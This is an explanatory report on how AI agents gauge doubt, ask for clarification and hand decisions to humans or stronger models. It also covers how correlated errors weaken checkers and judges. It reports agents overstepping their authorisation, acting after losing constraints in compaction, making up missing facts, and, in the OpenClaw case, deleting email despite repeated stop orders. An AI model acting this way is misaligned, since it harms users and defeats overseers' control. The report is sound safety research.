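| Agent's estimated chance of error | Deletions | Errors if calibrated | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | About 1 | 27 |
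| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 |

At the earlier threshold of 0.2%, the agent asks about the 100 doubtful deletions and carries out the other 900. Of those, 27 are errors, which cost $270,000 at $10,000 each. Asking a perfect reviewer about all 900 at $20 each would have cost $18,000.

Calibration alone is not enough for an agent to know when to stop. An agent that gave every one of these deletions a 3.7% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated, since 37 of the 1,000 are wrong, but it could not pick out the doubtful ones. Researchers measure the ability to pick them out with a statistic called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

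### Doubt about wishes, facts and authority

The right response depends on what the agent is unsure about. If the sales manager asks it to delete "former customers", it may be unsure whether that includes people who have only paused their accounts, which the sales manager can clarify. It may also be unsure whether a customer has an unsettled dispute. That is a question of fact, so another search or a more capable model might answer it. Finally, the agent may be unsure whether the sales manager has the authority to order the deletion of finance's records. The agent might find out who owns the records by searching, but only finance can give permission to delete them.

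The four signals mostly concern uncertainty about what the user wants and what the facts are, so there is reason to make authority to act a separate condition, as Armesto and Kolb's envelope does. A person or a system still has to estimate the probability that this condition is met.

### How error builds up over a long task

If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error in 1,000 steps is 63%. Yet no single step crosses the 0.2% threshold, so the agent never asks. Never asking is reasonable if each error does only separate damage, but not if all the steps feed into one final action, such as sending a report to a regulator, because every earlier error carries through to it.

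The assumption that errors are independent is also too simple. An agent may notice an error and fix it, which lowers the total error, or it may build on it. For example, if an agent wrongly merges two customers named Chen at step 40, later steps use the merged record as if it were correct. Their output may contain no sign of uncertainty, so a monitor that checks only the current step can miss the problem.

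Training can make the late part of a task riskier still. Arora and colleagues trained a small model to play Minesweeper, in which uncovering a mine ends the game. When only a win earned a reward, errors became much more frequent in the second half of the 12-turn game. They argue that once a win is unlikely, a safe move earns nothing, while a gamble might still win. When surviving earned half credit, the share of games that ended on a mine fell from 17.0% to 6.0%, and wins rose from 67.4% to 77.4%.

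### Do models decline questions they cannot answer?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the reasoning models often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

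*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used 2,079 questions that combine text and images. Under ordinary prompts, three frontier models still answered nearly all of the unanswerable ones. An extreme instruction to abstain raised one measure of correct abstention from 1% to 41%, and the paper concludes that the models suppress signs of doubt rather than lack them. The increase alone doesn't prove that, since such an instruction could also make a model decline questions it can answer.

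Rewards are one likely cause. If only success earns a reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right is always better than giving up. Arora and colleagues give a reward of 1 for success, *c* for falling back safely and 0 for an error, so an attempt pays only when its chance of success exceeds *c*. This is Chow's rule again, with the cost of declining equal to 1 − *c*. Standard training on these rewards often failed, however. In a maze game, every setting of *c* from 0.3 upwards produced an agent that always retreated to the safe square. Their alternative is to maximise

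(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error)).

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, which keeps training from settling on never trying.

A small model trained this way made errors on 79.1% of attempts at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, when the prompt told it always to answer. When the prompt told it to be careful, it made errors on 8.9%, and its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It avoided errors by declining at least 73% of the time, which is sensible for a model that can't solve most of the problems. The caution carried over to AbstentionBench, although the training covered only mathematics. Arora and colleagues did not test the method on coding agents or long tasks.

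### Do agents ask when instructions are incomplete?

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context (the facts needed to do the work) or the constraints (the permissions and prohibitions) are either ambiguous or missing. The study ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and manages what it reads, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the complete version and the three with something missing.

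| What was missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing prohibition tends to be harder for an agent to notice than a missing goal, because the agent can still finish the task. The 4.7% shows how seldom these agents stopped to find out whether there were any rules. It doesn't measure disobedience, since nobody had told them the rules. The published estimates imply that agents asked a question in at most about one in ten of these runs. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. With the same models, averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

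Chen, Trivedi and colleagues' *AppWorld-UL* (2026) includes a simulated user who answers the agents' questions, unlike the previous test. Each of its 516 tasks, set in imitations of everyday apps, contains an ambiguity, an impossible request, a need for approval, or some combination of these. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. An agent using GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, but 78.1% when the prompt already contained the user's answers, so much of the difficulty lay in getting those answers. On tasks they failed, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions. Some noticed that information was missing and made it up.

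Under the cost rule, an agent should also ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 kinds of software-operations task, each worded in 32 ways. Agents acted almost as often when the instruction described a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs), as when it described a contained one (65.5%). They were somewhat more sensitive to a vague target, but often guessed anyway. Among the runs in which they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% when the instruction named the exact object, but in only 8.6% when the reference was vaguest.

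Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete, whereas danger alone does not. Overall, agents acted on the wrong object or too broadly in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, depending on the model and harness. The models were mostly small or old, and only the instruction's wording indicated the stakes.

In other tests, too, models differed widely in how often they asked questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions with incomplete office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) corrupted the task description in a simulated science environment. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 62 episodes that it had completed with the full description, and in 59 of them it never asked what was missing. In *iPrefBench*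 (2026), a test of phone assistants, adding a clarification step raised the success rate, but a larger share of the questions were unnecessary.

### LEASH: handing over on two signals

LEASH turns a probe into a working escalation rule for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small model does the work by default and hands over to a stronger one, Claude Opus 5, when it seems likely to fail. The small model first attempts a set of practice tasks. Software records its internal state after it reads each task and after each action, and labels those states by whether the work succeeded. For a new state *h*, the doubt score is

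*u*(*h*) = *d*²(*h*, successes) − *d*²(*h*, failures),

where *d* is the distance to the average successful or failed state, adjusted for how much the states normally vary. A high score means that the new state looks more like past failures.

One gate checks the score before the first action, to catch tasks that are too hard. A second gate checks it after every action, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. If 1% of sound steps exceed the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent sound steps is 39%. LEASH therefore sets the second gate's threshold from the highest score in each practice task, rather than from the scores of individual steps.

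On OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, one small model completed 37.4% alone. When it handed 64% of tasks to Claude Opus 5, the success rate was 61.7% if those tasks were chosen at random and 73.7% under LEASH, about the same as using Opus for every task (72.9%). The two gates account for only part of the improvement over random selection, because the small model also keeps watching after a handover and can make Opus reconsider an action. Without that feature, the success rate was 67.9%.

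The signal at individual steps is weak. Wang and colleagues report its AUROC for two models, at 0.61 and 0.58. Token probabilities scored 0.49 and 0.54, which is close to guessing. The score before the first action did better on one model, at 0.75, but reached only 0.60 on the other, where token probabilities scored 0.67.

LEASH's results also depend on who receives the handover. A stronger model can take over a task that is too hard for a weaker one, but it can't clarify what the user wants or give the finance department's permission. A human reviewer could do both, but would struggle to take over 64% of an agent's tasks.

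### Acting beyond granted authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed what a user has authorised. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. Each task leaves the forbidden action technically possible, offers a permitted way to finish, and includes a simulated user who answers if the agent asks.

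Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. The tasks were developed from cases in which agents had overstepped, and they put agents under similar pressures, so 19.2% is not the rate in ordinary use. Some violations could also have been missed, because only the actions listed for each task counted.

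Overall, agents overstepped almost as often with high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as with low (19.3%). They overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would directly harm safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures in the task led to more violations (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in it (17.6%).

Agents overstepped their limits in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more often when the limits are easy to see. Even if it did cause all of it, having agents ask in every run would lower the overall rate only from 19.2% to 14.0%.

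Those tasks had a five-minute limit, so the user's instruction probably stayed in the model's context, the limited amount of text it works from, throughout. On long tasks the instruction may be lost, because many harnesses replace older text with a summary when the context fills up, a process called compaction. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the summary keeps the goal but omits the limits on what the agent may do.

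Their main experiment separately varied the pressure to finish, whether the constraints stayed in the context, and whether a forbidden action was available. It covered five models and six kinds of work in 1,200 runs. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, combining high-pressure and low-pressure runs.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints kept | 0% | 9.3% |
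| Constraints removed | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros in the first column follow from the design, since an agent can't take an action that isn't available. Pressure had less effect than the constraints. With the constraints removed and a forbidden action available, pressure raised violations from 49.3% to 60.7%.

In ten further kinds of work, all under pressure, agents violated the constraints in 62% of 250 runs when the constraints were missing and in none of 250 when they were present. The first experiment found a 9.3% violation rate with the constraints in place, so the zero doesn't hold generally. A final comparison isolated the effect of compaction in four kinds of work with high violation rates. Agents committed no violations in 100 runs when the summaries kept the constraints, but did so in 87% of runs when the summaries left them out. The researchers removed the constraints on purpose,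 so the experiment doesn't measure how often real summaries lose them.

### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, an AI agent apparently lost an instruction to wait for approval when its earlier conversation was summarised. Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. The instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to". According to Goldman (2026) in Fortune, this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On the real one, the agent began deleting email. Screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing and telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

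Willison quotes Yue as saying that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary lost the instruction to wait. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and told others she might have missed some. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent later replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence against Yue's explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction.

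If Yue is right, the approval rule existed only as text in the agent's context, and the tool that deleted email worked with or without it. Weeks of success on a small inbox could not reveal the problem because that inbox never filled the context. Copying the rule into every summary would keep it in the context, and Ying and colleagues' results suggest this would help a great deal. But the model would still have to follow the rule, and agents in both studies sometimes broke limits they could see. Requiring Yue's approval in the mail tool itself before each deletion would have worked even if the model had lost the instruction.

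So far, more capable agents have not shown more restraint. Across Zhang and colleagues' 24 combinations, the share of tasks an agent completed had no correlation with how often it exceeded its authority. The problem may still shrink as models improve, since many of the worst results above come from small or old models, training can teach caution, and stronger models have appeared since these tests. But incidents continue. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a case from November 2026 in which Claude also deleted a year of lecture notes, though one case doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

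Better judgement helps most with limits that nobody wrote down or that the agent can no longer see. When Ying and colleagues removed the constraints in the ten further kinds of work, the best of their five models overstepped in 30% of runs and the worst in 92%. Judgement matters less for a rule such as "wait for approval before deleting email", because the mail tool can enforce it whichever model is running.

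## What does disagreement reveal, and what does it miss?

A rule that stops an agent only when it shows doubt will miss errors the agent makes confidently. A second judge may object to some of these errors, so a gate can hand over to a human whenever the agent and the judge disagree. The gate will still miss errors that both make, because they will agree.

### Five kinds of disagreement

| Who or what disagrees | What it usually indicates | What it can miss |
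|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | The model is unsure, so its answer varies by chance | An error the model makes every time |
| Different models | The question is hard or ambiguous, or one model knows something another doesn't | An error that all the models learned from similar data |
| An agent and its checker | The action is wrong, or the checker lacks information | A kind of flaw the checker tends to overlook |
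| Sensors measuring the same thing | At least one is faulty | A fault that affects all of them alike |
| Two people with authority over the agent | Nobody has settled whose wishes come first | A harm that neither has noticed |

In the first four rows, better evidence can often show who or what is wrong. But two managers can disagree without either being mistaken, so more evidence won't tell the agent what to do. A checker's objection needs careful reading because it may only mean that the checker lacks information, as Claude Code's classifier sometimes does.

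Disagreement between sources can identify a classifier's errors better than its low confidence does. *The record is part of the task* (2026) tested a classifier on aviation incidents, each described in two written records. The classifier gave different answers for the two records in 11.3% of cases. Those cases contained more of its errors than an equal number of its least confident answers, whether reviewers had time for 1% of cases or 30%. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that consulting a second source of evidence can be more useful than re-examining the first.

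### How shared errors defeat redundancy

Engineers also use disagreement to mask faults. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority's output. If each of three versions fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 0.03% of inputs. If the failures are not independent, the true rate can be far higher.

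Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of an agent's bad actions, and the gate escalates when only one objects. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad actions get past both. If each misses 60% of what the other misses, 6% get past both. The table shows what happens to 1,000 bad actions.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkers object | 810 | 860 |
| They disagree, so a human decides | 180 | 80 |
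| Both approve | 10 | 60 |

The pair of checkers with shared errors lets through six times as many bad actions as the other pair, and the checkers disagree about none of them. This pair also disagrees less than half as often overall, so a company that monitored only the disagreement rate could mistake it for the better pair.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

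The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, and 23 of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of them. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from both universities shared faults. Some students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Four treated comparing the cosines of angles as equivalent to comparing the angles, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that it is useless.

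AI coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometric error, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

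Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which two sound programs can easily outvote. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of voting, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

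### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises.

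Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since models with little else in common can choose the same plausible wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' errors on each question as a baseline. The 38 models still shared more errors than chance would explain. They also used a compression program to measure how far the models' free-form writing followed the same patterns. The pairs that differed most in their writing had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. A designer could use such a measure to choose checkers, although the relationship between writing similarity and shared errors was weak.

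Judging a proposed action is more like choosing between two options. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which happens to be the same as for the two checkers that jointly miss 6%.

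Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built on smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate they are. On 400 questions that both groups answered, the majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93% of the time, and that of the ten weaker ones only 60%, counting ties as errors.

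An escalation rule based on disagreement also depends on how often unanimous judges are wrong, because it never asks a human when they agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy. The study counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

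Shared errors are rarer in some subjects than in others. In Liu (2026), *LLMs as a Jury*, models from different developers, working separately, never all gave the same wrong answer to any of 60 competition-mathematics problems, but they did so on 3.0% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of questions in a broad knowledge test. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that fail usually give different answers, and their disagreement reveals the error. A checker that can only approve or block has one way to be wrong about a given action, so two such checkers always agree when both are wrong.

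### Measuring whether a checker is independent

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this concern to software development, where AI models now write code, defend it and probe it for weaknesses. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in situation *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the tester misses it. If the two err independently within each situation, the chance that a flaw is introduced and escapes is

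E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The first term is the product of the two average error rates. The second, the covariance, is positive when the builder and the tester tend to make errors in the same situations.

Suppose 90% of situations are easy, and builder and tester each err in 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each errs in 55% of those. Each then errs in 10% of situations overall, so the first term is 1%. The actual escape rate is 3.25%, because most escapes come from the hard situations. This can happen even if builder and tester have nothing in common except the difficulty of the work. Ghanem argues that similar training increases the overlap, because a model is unlikely to flag a pattern it treats as normal.

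Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the tester's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the tester misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. The planted flaws need to be about as hard to find as the builder's, or the ratio will partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

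Buying the tester from another company removes only part of the overlap, because companies train their models on much of the same public data. Conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs don't share a model's tendencies, so they can check more independently for the flaws they cover. In the database example, a fixed rule that compares owner fields with permissions is likely to complement a language model better than a second language model would. None of these checks will find an error in the specification itself. Ghanem offers a framework and testable hypotheses, and notes that nobody has yet directly measured whether the builder, defender and breaker all fail together.

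Testing can't establish whether agents fail independently when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low, just as it can't establish a single agent's error rate. Butler and Finelli make this argument about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

### Robots that check one another

Ramaswamy and Wang (2026), in *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, simulated a cell in which three robot arms assemble parts. Their control system, which includes cross-checks among the robots, detected 99.6% of anomalies over 10,000 episodes, compared with 2.1% for a single robot.

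A baseline this low suggests that a robot working alone could hardly notice the simulated faults, and the gap would probably shrink if the faults were more obvious. The system also added graded permissions and rules for coordinating the robots, so cross-checking may not explain the whole gap.

Running 10,000 episodes reduces the effect of chance, but every episode relies on the same assumptions. Ramaswamy and Wang used measurements from NIST, the US standards agency, of a robot arm's accuracy to set the size of the faults. This makes the fault sizes realistic, but it doesn't establish how often several arms would go wrong in the same way, for example because of one bad calibration. If 5% of faults affected all three arms alike and the cross-check missed them, the detection rate would fall to about 95%.

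### Two aviation cases

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330. According to the official French report, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the accident began with a "temporary inconsistency between the measured airspeeds". According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system reacted as designed by rejecting the airspeed data, disengaging the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switching to a mode with fewer protections.

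The captain had left two copilots at the controls. Neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. A procedure for unreliable airspeed existed, but neither called for it. The aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. The disagreement had correctly triggered a handover, but the copilots were not prepared for it.

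An automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time and did not check whether they disagreed. Indonesia's official report on the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 found that the sensor in use was reading about 21 degrees too high, which caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false reading, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

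Before US regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in 2020, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors. If their readings differ too much, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. The comparison can't show which sensor is right, but that matters less here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The A330's crew had far more to take over because they had lost the autopilot and reliable airspeed readings at the same time.

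Railways have an easier safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red.

### Voting when the stakes are uneven

A majority vote settles a disagreement without interrupting anyone, but it discards the minority's answer, even when it is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including about nine-tenths of those the majority got wrong. Sending every split vote to an expert would have exposed those errors, but it would also have sent the expert every question on which even one model disagreed with a correct majority.

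Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose three independent checkers each miss 10% of bad actions and wrongly object to 2% of good ones. Of 10,000 actions, 100 are bad, and asking a perfect reviewer costs $20. The table omits the cost of the about 12 good actions that the majority wrongly blocks.

| Rule | Bad actions let through | Questions asked | Cost at $100 per bad action | Cost at $10,000 per bad action |
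|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 2.8 | 0 | $280 | $28,000 |
| Any objection goes to a human | 0.1 | 682 | About $13,700 | About $14,600 |

A majority vote is much cheaper than the other rule when mistakes cost $100, but about twice as expensive when they cost $10,000. The vote's result is the same in both cases because it depends only on the checkers' opinions, not on the cost of each kind of error. If the checkers share errors, both rules let more bad actions through, and asking more often doesn't catch the ones that all three approve.

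### When two people give conflicting orders

Suppose the sales manager tells the database agent to delete the 300 records, and a finance officer tells it to keep them. If the agent follows the latest instruction, the two can overrule each other indefinitely. If it counts votes, three people in sales who want a tidy database will outvote the one person in finance who needs the records for a dispute.

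It is better to assign each kind of decision to an owner before work begins, so that finance decides about its own records. If ownership is unclear or shared, the agent should send both instructions to someone with authority over both people. It should not choose whichever person is easier to reach or more likely to agree.

Until that person answers, an instruction to stop should normally override an instruction to proceed, if waiting is safe. Ghanem distinguishes authority over what a system should do from authority to halt it, and a company can assign the two differently. For example, it could let many people stop a deletion but only the owner of the records allow it. But anyone with the right to stop the agent can delay its work, so someone senior has to resolve the conflict promptly.

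Stopping is not always the cautious choice. If one manager orders an agent to disconnect a server that hackers may have entered, and another orders it to keep the server running for customers, either course could do serious harm. The company therefore has to decide in advance which order the agent should follow until someone senior responds.

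## What should happen when nobody answers in time?

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California began using Electric Elves, a system of software agents, to manage members' meetings. Each agent, called Friday, could report that its user would be late, postpone or cancel a meeting, or volunteer its user to give a talk. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the system first dealt with unanswered questions.

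At first, a Friday agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for the answer. Colleagues wasted time waiting in the meeting room because the missing user's agent sent them no message. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. When Pynadath did not answer in time, his Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. After another timeout, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give.

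### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues concluded that before an agent asks a human for a decision, it should plan what to do if nobody answers. They call this plan a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that each either hand the decision to someone or allow more time. In the strategy H(5)A, the human H has five minutes to answer, and then the agent A decides. H alone means waiting indefinitely, and A alone means never asking. D is an action that allows more time, such as postponing a meeting, so HDHA means that the agent asks, postpones the meeting, gives the human longer to answer, and finally decides.

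The value of "ask, then act at time *T*" depends on how good each party's decision is, how soon the human is likely to answer, and how much the wait costs. Let *u* be the value of the user's decision and *a* the value of the agent's. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *S*(*T*) the chance that no answer has come by time *T*, and *W*(*t*) the cost of leaving the decision open until *t*. The expected utility is then

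EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) [*u* − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*a* − *W*(*T*)].

The integral covers the cases in which the user answers before *T*. The last term covers the cases in which nobody answers, so the agent decides for itself after the full wait. In the original model, decision quality can also change over time, but constant values are enough here.

To find the best *T*, differentiate. The terms in *W*(*T*) cancel, and dividing by *S*(*T*) shows that waiting a little longer pays as long as

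λ(*T*) (*u* − *a*) > *W*′(*T*),

where λ(*T*) = *f*(*T*)/*S*(*T*) is the rate at which answers arrive, given that none has come so far. The left side is what another minute of waiting is likely to gain, and the right side is what it costs.

Suppose the user's decision about a meeting is worth $100 and Friday's decision is worth $40. Users take ten minutes on average to answer and are equally likely to answer in any minute, so λ is 0.1. Keeping colleagues waiting for *t* minutes costs 0.2*t*² dollars, which is $5 for five minutes and $45 for fifteen. Waiting is worthwhile as long as 0.1 × 60 > 0.4*T*, so Friday should take the decision back after 15 minutes. The table also shows a riskier decision, such as cancelling an important meeting, where Friday's judgement is worth −$500 on average.

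| Strategy | Friday's decision worth $40 | Friday's decision worth −$500 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $40 | −$500 |
| Ask, then act after 5 minutes | $60 | −$268 |
| Ask, then act after 15 minutes | $69 | −$52 |
| Ask, then act after 30 minutes | $65 | $38 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | $60 | $60 |

The five-minute limit is reasonable for the first decision but disastrous for the second, for which the formula gives a limit of 150 minutes. By then the user has almost certainly answered.

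An agent has reason to wait less time for a user who is slower to answer. When Friday contacted users on a handheld device, answers took an hour on average. At that rate, the best limit for the first decision falls from 15 minutes to two and a half, because each extra minute of waiting is less likely to bring an answer.

If each minute of waiting does the same harm and an answer is always equally likely, neither side of the inequality changes, so the agent should either act at once or wait indefinitely. A deadline helps when each further minute does more harm or an answer becomes less likely. Silence is often evidence that an answer has become less likely. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user is at the desk, where answers take five minutes on average, and a 30% chance that the user has gone home and won't see the question. After 15 minutes of silence, the chance that the user is at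 the desk is only about 10%, and the chance of an answer in the next minute has fallen from 13% to 2%.

Postponing the meeting to give the user more time to answer can be better than any choice of deadline. A 15-minute postponement causes $10 of inconvenience, but nobody sits in the meeting room during that time, and there is a 78% chance that the user answers. If Friday then allows another 15 minutes before acting, the expected value of the first decision rises from $69 to $83. For the riskier decision, postponing and then waiting indefinitely raises it from $60 to $81. Scerri and colleagues show that postponing helps most when the user is neither almost certain to answer soon nor unlikely to answer at all. The inconvenience also grows with repetition. An early version of Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, and the later version could postpone a meeting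 at most three times.

The paper's estimates for Electric Elves follow the same pattern. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once scored 14.8, waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking before acting scored 41.9. For a large meeting where the user was absent and had only a passive part, asking first scored no better than acting at once (14.6), and postponing the meeting between asking and acting lowered the score to 7.7.

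The researchers replaced the fixed limit with a planner that chose a strategy for each meeting and changed it as the user moved around. Users could also set absolute rules, such as never letting Friday act by itself in the last five minutes before a meeting. The system served ten users from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the serious early mistakes recurred under the planner, but the users belonged to the group that had built it, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. The model also assumes that a user who answers is right, and it treats each question in isolation, although someone who is sent many questions is less likely to answer any of them promptly.

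### Choosing a default

When the deadline passes, the system has to weigh the harm of a wrong action against the harm of inaction. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead and is wrong, and *N* the loss if it was right and nobody carries it out. Going ahead is better when

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*N*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that deleting finance's records is wrong, and a wrong deletion would cost $10,000. The expected loss from deleting them is $500, while keeping them for another week costs almost nothing, so the gate should block the deletion. Now suppose an agent detects what looks like an intruder on a server, with a 30% chance of a false alarm. Disconnecting the server needlessly would cost $20,000, and leaving a real intruder there would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $6,000 if the agent disconnects the server and $350,000 if it doesn't. The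 value of *p* has to be estimated from the kind of action that triggers a question, because these are wrong more often than the agent's actions in general.

Blocking and proceeding are only two of the available defaults.

| Default | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Deletions, payments and publications that can wait | Leaving the work undone may do harm |
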